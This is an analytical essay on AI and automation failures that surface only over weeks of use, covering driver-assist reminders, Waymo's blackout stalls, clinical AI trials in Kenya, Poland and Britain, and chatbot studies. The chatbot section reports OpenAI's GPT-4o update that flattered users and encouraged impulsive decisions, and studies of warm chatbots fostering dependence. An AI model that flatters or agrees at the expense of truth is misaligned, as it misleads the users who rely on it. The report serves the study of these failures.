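| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The silent reminders became 26% more frequent, apparently because drivers kept their hands off the wheel more. In video of the seconds around the reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. They also looked away from the road more and did more unrelated tasks. They put their hands back on the wheel no faster than before, and took them off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. An evaluator who counted only escalations and lockouts would miss these changes and conclude that the reminders were teaching people to pay attention.

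Similarly, when Seymour Cash joined Anthropic's office shop, discounts fell and refunds rose. In both cases, the policed behaviour became rarer and a related one became more common.

The trial has several weaknesses. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that person's behavior. About half of the silent reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect, so a reminder doesn't always mean inattention. The cars ran 12 different software versions during the study. Because Mueller and colleagues coded only the moments around reminders, they can't say how attentive people were over a whole trip.

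Finding this particular failure may not take a month. Drivers' behaviour changed noticeably after the first week, and Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people developed an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief use. A few test-track sessions might have been enough if they were long enough for drivers to get bored.

### Complacency or good judgement

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), which summarizes both studies, suggests that the Volvo drivers became "bolder or more complacent". A more charitable reading is that they learned when it was safe to look away. The Volvo table can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record traffic conditions. Its percentages would be the same whether drivers stopped checking the road because nothing had gone wrong so far, or used good judgement, picking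 up a sandwich on an empty straight and putting it down when traffic built up.

There is some evidence that drivers judge well when to relax. Reagan and colleagues describe an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers on set routes just after introducing them to partial automation and again after they had used it for six weeks. The drivers' mental workload with the system on had fallen on the simpler highway but not on the more complex one, as one would expect if people relax where it is safer. Even then, their workload was higher with the automation than without it, so they had not stopped paying attention. As the month went on, Volvo's group B also ate and groomed much more while using Pilot Assist but used their phones and the car's screens less, perhaps because they saw those as riskier.

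Glancing away from a road that looks empty may be complacency, because the road may no longer be empty when the driver looks back. In another experiment that Reagan and colleagues cite, researchers told drivers to watch for an automation failure, but some still turned to other tasks and did not recover when it happened.

The Tesla results also suggest that drivers learned the timing of the alarm. A driver who looks up when the blue light flashes is following a schedule that depends only partly on road conditions, and may be inattentive both in heavy traffic and on an empty highway. IIHS president David Harkey similarly said that a system that accepts a nudge as attention will train people to nudge.

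Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in several ways:

- They could code the traffic ahead at the start of each distraction. With good judgement, distractions would become more concentrated in easy moments as the month went on, whereas complacency would spread them into harder ones. The Teslas had cameras facing the road, so some of this footage may already exist.
- They could shorten the silent stage in week 4 for half of the drivers, without telling them. Those who relied on its usual length would get more escalated warnings.
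- They could bring the same drivers to a track on the first and last days and have the system miss a soft obstacle. Complacent drivers should react later on the last day. This would also show directly what a month of use adds to a standard takeover test.

None of these would measure crash risk, which needs far more driving. The 29 Volvo drivers together produced only about 139 hours of usable highway video.

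### Hands-free and supervised self-driving

Newer systems allow hands-free driving and use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Drivers no longer need to nudge the wheel, but the camera may encourage a similar trick. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on both IIHS studies, describes "check behaviors," in which a driver may glance at the road just long enough to prevent an alert, without taking in what is there.

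The investigation concerned two fatal crashes in cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. One driver was looking for directions on the car's screen, and the other was impaired and using a phone. Wu's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) reports that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board cited the Tesla reminder study at the board's meeting. The crashes show that distraction with hands-free systems can be fatal, but two crashes can't show whether drivers become more distracted the longer they use them.

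By contrast, Tesla says in *Article 39*, its case for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that the system "does not induce complacency". This Level 2 system also changes lanes, makes turns and handles junctions. Tesla reports that the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. It also reports that its drivers have 40–69% fewer major collisions with the system on than when driving manually with active safety features.

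The collision figures are a serious argument, since crashes are what matter most. But Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust them for traffic density, weather or time of day, and people may switch the system on when driving is easy. The warning rate is weaker evidence, because the earlier Tesla drivers learned to avoid warnings. The complacency claim rests on lane changes in engineering vehicles in Europe, during which over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror. Drivers in a manufacturer's test programme are a poor guide to how owners behave after a month. Tesla could provide better evidence if it reported warnings according to how many weeks each owner has had the system.

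*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* covers many more people than the IIHS trials. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from automation on real roads, about two-thirds of them with manufacturers' own systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision, assuming both cars kept their speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this low point came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A simulator test that stops measuring when the driver first touches a control would miss it.

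Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when their car approached the one ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were watching. But the clips have no video of the driver, so they can't show who was looking at a phone, and the study doesn't follow people from their first week.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interviewed 17 users of Tesla's supervised system, and several said they used it for at least 90% of their driving. Interviews help explain why people trust the system, but Michaelis's study of a reading robot showed how far people's accounts can differ from video of what they did.

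Drivers clearly still adapt to these newer systems, but it is unknown whether they become less attentive over a month, as groups A and B did. Finding out would require filming new users week by week in another trial.

### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

Some failures appear only when many machines are deployed, even for a short time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

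A Waymo car has no driver to supervise it, but it can ask remote staff for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

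According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above normal and answers slowed down, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

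The city's account, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), is harsher. It says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's figures, as 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

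A test with one car could not have revealed this failure, because that car would have got an answer promptly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after five minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next request will take two and a half minutes to reach the staff. The real numbers aren't public, and at a hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. Stalled cars can also block each other, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so freeing one may mean moving another first.

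More driving on ordinary days would not have helped much either. The 829 cars added 829 unit-days to Waymo's record, but they were all in the same blackout, so they count as one observation of this failure. A simulation could have found the problem with little effort by sending the remote staff hundreds of requests at once, if someone had thought of a blackout that large.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both are specific to blackouts, so a flood or another event that makes hundreds of cars hesitate at once could still overwhelm the staff.

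## AI advice in clinics over months of routine care

Medical AI often does well on stored cases but disappoints in clinics. An early example is Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was accurate in validation. When Beede and colleagues (2020) studied it in Thai clinics, some photographs were too poor for it to grade, slow internet connections delayed results, and patients sent for further examination had to travel.

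A few days in a clinic would have exposed most of those problems. Two later studies lasted long enough to show how clinicians gradually change once AI advice is part of their daily work. Clinicians in Kenya made better use of the advice as the weeks passed, while doctors in Poland seem to have become worse at working without it.

### How AI Consult reviews a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers an AI tool that commented on a visit when they pressed a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

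The next version, AI Consult, doesn't wait for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician types in the patient's electronic record. On leaving a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
2. The model's instructions include a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines and examples of each level of warning. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
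3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.
4. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it alone. After a change, the model checks the record again.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

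From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Fifty-seven clinicians had it and 49 did not. For the second group, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so Korom and colleagues could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

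### Fewer errors in the notes

To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They scored each visit's history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

The main analysis starts on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below follow from the relative reductions and the numbers of visits needed to avoid one error that Korom and colleagues report.

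| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction, from 1 March | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

These doctors were strict, finding a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits. Yet only 4.3% of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors can't have stopped people recovering. Two doctors who read the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (the agreement score was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This makes the results noisier, but it shouldn't favour either group, because the doctors didn't know which group each record came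 from.

A more serious problem is that they could judge only what the clinician had written down. A clinician who asks about a cough and doesn't record the answer looks the same as one who never asked. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be better record-keeping. Better record-keeping explains less of the improvement in treatment, because medicines are recorded either way.

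Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Among them, 3.8% in the AI group weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some had come in wanting a prescription and got one. Judging a trial by patient satisfaction could therefore reward bad prescribing.

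The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits, and several authors work for Penda. A more independent trial was therefore badly needed.

### From ignored warnings to fewer warnings

Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category still gave a red warning. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both in the AI group, whose clinicians could see the warnings, and in the other group, whose clinicians couldn't. A two-week trial would probably have made the tool look useless. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% in the AI group but was still about 40% in the other.

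Initial training can't explain the change, because the AI group had already received it. One cause was speed. Penda's staff sat in with clinicians and found that advice often came too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Testing before the launch had missed this, although, as with Waymo's stalled taxis, a laboratory could have found the fault by sending hundreds of requests together. Penda rewrote the software so that it answered in under three seconds on average.

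Some clinicians also wrote up visits afterward, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so even fast advice was useless. Penda coached them to type during the visit, which was a big change for some of them.

Penda also had to adapt the tool to its clinics. Early versions gave red warnings for missing details of a patient's history that Penda's clinicians didn't normally record. The clinicians' feedback also helped Penda stop the tool from suggesting tests that the clinics couldn't do. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4–7% in later weeks. Complaints continued, though. One clinician kept getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

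In March Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the warnings. Respected colleagues gave weekly coaching, and each clinician in the AI group was shown their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with much of the improvement. That is plausible, but the software had also become faster and its warnings more relevant shortly before the campaign. Penda could have separated the effects of these changes by starting the coaching a month later in half of the clinics.

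Ranking people by their red warnings also gives them a reason to clear the warnings by any means. A clinician might just reword a note, much as Tesla drivers silenced their car's reminders by nudging the wheel. But the share of visits in which the *first* check was red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians had learned from the tool how to avoid some warnings before seeing them, though this could have been through better medicine or just through writing notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag.

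The most dangerous time may have been the start of the deployment, when the tool's warnings weren't yet displaying reliably. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit early in the first month. The tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which checks hidden from the clinician had also come back red. Penda's review found no case in which the tool's advice itself caused harm.

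### What a medical benchmark leaves out

OpenAI's HealthBench scores a model's replies to written health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. GPT-4o would have got the same score in February as in April. In Penda's clinics, the reduction in treatment errors from using the same model grew from 4% to 13% over that time. The margins of error overlap, but the left-in-red rates changed in the same direction and by much more.

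OpenAI reports that HealthBench scores doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3, but acknowledges that use in real clinics has grown slowly. A higher-scoring model might not have helped at Penda. Models like o3 reason at length before answering, and Penda judged that a quick reply mattered more than the extra accuracy, because a warning has to arrive before the patient leaves with the wrong tablets.

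A benchmark is still the better way to check the advice itself. To find out whether a new model follows Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, for example, Penda would learn far more from a few hundred written cases than from waiting for enough patients with meningitis to come in.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The more independent trial came out in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

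Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. A panel of family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Unlike the earlier error ratings, this outcome doesn't depend mainly on how well the clinician writes notes.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For instance, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the other.

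The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Its result makes an effect that large unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the 1,000, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A newer model than GPT-4o might catch problems that it missed, but it wouldn't fix the main weakness, which is that clinicians often didn't fully follow sound warnings. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, and AI Consult may do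 more for patients when it comes with Penda's coaching.

The trial's timing could also have hidden some of the tool's benefit, because the trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended. If Penda's clinicians were assigned to groups afresh, about half of those in the new comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. Any good habits they had picked up from it would have improved the comparison group's care and made the tool look less useful than it is.

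Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a clinical officer named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If the child had gone home undiagnosed, nothing might have gone wrong for two weeks, and the trial would then have recorded no treatment failure. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a longer follow-up could measure it.

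### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

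Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, made by Olympus, in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the tool turned on automatically on some dates and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied the days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

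| Period | AI | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | Not yet installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

A test of the AI alone could not detect the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, because it only plays recorded videos to the software and counts how many growths the software marks. It does not measure the doctor's performance, which can get worse even when the software does very well on the test.

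An ordinary randomised trial would miss the fall too, because it would compare days with AI to days without it over the same three months (the bottom two rows of the table). On that comparison, AI raises detection by 2.9 percentage points. Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the tool arrived, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Measuring the fall requires a record from before the system arrives, like the one Sung and colleagues made in the Roomba homes.

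The drop in detections may have been mostly in less serious growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

### Workload, patients and habits

One objection is that the doctors were busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics began using AI. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths with or without AI.

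According to the paper, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots with patients from the waiting list. The study counts only diagnostic procedures, so some of the apparent increase just replaced screening work. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the figures suggest, and a count that included screening would show whether it did. However, patients from a waiting list may differ from those the centres had been seeing before, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have affected the results.

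The later group of patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. With age and sex taken into account, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after clinics introduced the AI. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift for other reasons over so short a time, but that argument applies equally to loss of skill from using AI. A change of habit seems more likely to me. Doctors who are used to the AI pointing things out may search less thoroughly even when it is off, and that habit could fade quickly once the AI is gone for good.

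van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, argue that shifting attention to other parts of the job isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it off. Separate measurement is a good idea, since an average over all procedures would hide the problem. The case for practice sessions is weaker, because the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days and those were the days when their detection fell. Deliberate training might work better than ordinary days without AI, but nobody has shown this.

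In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. One option would be to install the AI at half of the centres three months later than at the others. If detection fell at the centres still waiting for the AI, the suspension of screening, or something else at the time, would better explain the drop.

### After the AI is taken away

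A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
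|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This conflicts with the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which fits a change of habit. The trials also counted different things. The Norwegian measure ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it might not show the same change if the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas.

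The Norwegian trial has the opposite weakness to the Polish one, because ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three months is a short time in which to lose skill, but the less experienced Norwegian doctors' procedures after the AI's removal came, on average, nearly two years after their first in the study. They would have been improving over that time anyway. The experienced doctors' results are more useful here, and the trial's margin of error for them excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one.

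How much a temporary loss of skill matters to a hospital depends on how often its doctors will have to work without the AI. It matters little if the system is always on, but a lot if the system fails for a day, because the doctors would be at their worst then.

### A stethoscope that few doctors used

Trials of other AI systems in primary care have had mixed results. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, describes one trial in which AI readings of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, software that searched medical records for signs of dementia didn't increase diagnoses by itself, but did when patients also filled in a questionnaire. The review also covers an AI test for glaucoma in Australian practices that couldn't get usable images from a substantial share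 of patients, so the trouble the Thai clinics had with photographs persists.

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial of an AI stethoscope at 205 British general practices. They randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and 109 to continue as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical activity, and its three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, check these for three conditions.

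After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope were diagnosing heart failure no more often than those without it. Their rate was 6% lower, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. The most likely reason is that doctors hardly used the device. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year, in practices with about 700,000 registered patients. With so few examinations, even an excellent device would be unlikely to change the total number of diagnoses much.

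Patients whom doctors examined with the device were diagnosed with heart failure nearly twice as often as similar patients in the other practices, and with an irregular heart rhythm about three times as often. This is weaker evidence, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), because the trial assigned practices at random but doctors chose which patients to examine. They may well have picked people they already suspected of having heart trouble. Researchers can't correct for those suspicions by matching patients on age and medical history.

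In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker says that use declined over time in some practices because the device added steps to appointments and didn't connect well with the electronic record. A demonstration would have shown the extra steps, but not that doctors would gradually stop tolerating them. Penda had a similar problem with its first, button-operated tool and solved much of it by making the next version run automatically. A stethoscope still needs a clinician to use it, but its makers could cut the extra steps by sending results straight to the record. Monthly figures for each practice would show whether doctors kept using it.

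## Four weeks of daily conversation with a chatbot

Developers mostly judge chatbots one reply at a time. In a safety test, they send a dangerous request and check whether the model refuses. In a preference test, they ask people which of two replies they prefer. Other tests look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of the truth. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a common method is to ask "Are you sure?" after an answer and count how often the model changes it.

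People who use a chatbot for company or advice, however, may talk to it for months. Over that time, it may store notes about them, and they may come to rely on it.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

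The new version did well on standard questions in mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI's safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, didn't block it either. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

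OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so this reward probably pushed the model towards flattery and weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

The A/B test was the closest thing to a live trial, but it failed because its score favors a more flattering model if people enjoy flattery. Adding users would have made the score more precise without correcting this bias. Running the test longer would have helped only if people tire of flattery.

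OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong, so this failure appeared within days rather than weeks. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use changes over time. A simple sycophancy test before launch could have caught the problem, even if that explains how the training went wrong. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

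### Nine versions of ChatGPT for 981 people

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a much longer test of the same model. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, and some could talk about anything.

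Only the people who chose their own topics used the chatbot in the way a live-in pilot requires. The others were completing assigned tasks, even though they did so at home for four weeks.

Questionnaires covered four outcomes:

- Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4.
- Time spent with friends, family and other people, from 0 to 5.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.
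- Problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

In the revised version of the study, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

Only the comparison between assigned groups can support a claim about cause. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, so the groups should have been alike at the start, and any large difference at the end would probably have come from the chatbot. But participants chose how much to talk to it, and their average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may use the chatbot more and also be lonelier in the fourth week. The researchers adjusted for loneliness on the first day, but that doesn't account for a later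 break-up. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warns against treating the link as proof that heavier use causes harm.

The first version of the study, from March 2025, reached a different conclusion. It reported that people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people with a text chatbot who used it for the same amount of time. But the version people were given affected how long they used it, from about 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual with text than with the engaging voice, so matching people on time compares keener text users with more typical voice users and loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

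The extra minutes are a weak test of whether time with a chatbot is itself harmful. The engaging voice led people to spend about 40% more time with the chatbot than text did, and they were not measurably worse off. But the difference was less than two minutes a day, and something else about the voice could have offset any harm.

The null result has limits too. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the study as a whole, but the holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any jump in the first few days. OpenAI says in its summary of this and a companion study that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of people. A harm confined to that group could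 be serious and barely change the average for 981 people.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's warmth more precisely. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes to push its replies in a chosen direction. Their vector pushed Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open model, towards relationship-building behaviour, such as joking, showing emotion, claiming its own experiences and taking a personal interest in the user.

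Multiplying the vector by a number, λ (lambda), sets its strength. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at 0 it behaves normally, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Users can't easily talk the model out of the chosen setting, which is an advantage over a written instruction to be friendly. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the steps in warmth and that the replies stayed coherent.

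In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

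The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Little change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, slightly faster with warm models |
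| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, slightly faster with warm models |

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish the pleasure of an experience from the drive to repeat it. People can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

The evidence on liking is strong. People liked the warm models much more in the first session, so a developer who tested only that session would have picked one of them. The gap later narrowed, about half because people came to like the warm models less and half because they came to like the cold ones more. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed a little over two weeks after the trial ended. This supports the idea that ratings of single replies, like the thumbs-up data OpenAI used, overvalue charm.

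The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The rise could reflect attachment that had built up all month, or just a reaction to the end of the study. The extra rise with warmer models was only barely statistically significant.

Participants' behavior offers limited evidence. At the end, they could say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, or skip it, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials, so some of that difference may come from who was in each. Stronger evidence comes from a question about whether people wanted AI companionship in future. A month with a warm model raised scores by nearly six points compared with a cold one, while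 a single conversation with a warm model had no clear effect a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a sign of dependency. A quarter of people would have landed in this group if each measure had drifted up or down at random, so the difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the pattern appears in one extra person for every 23 who talk to a warm model rather than a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

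People liked the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) best and grew most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

### Better moods, but no better health

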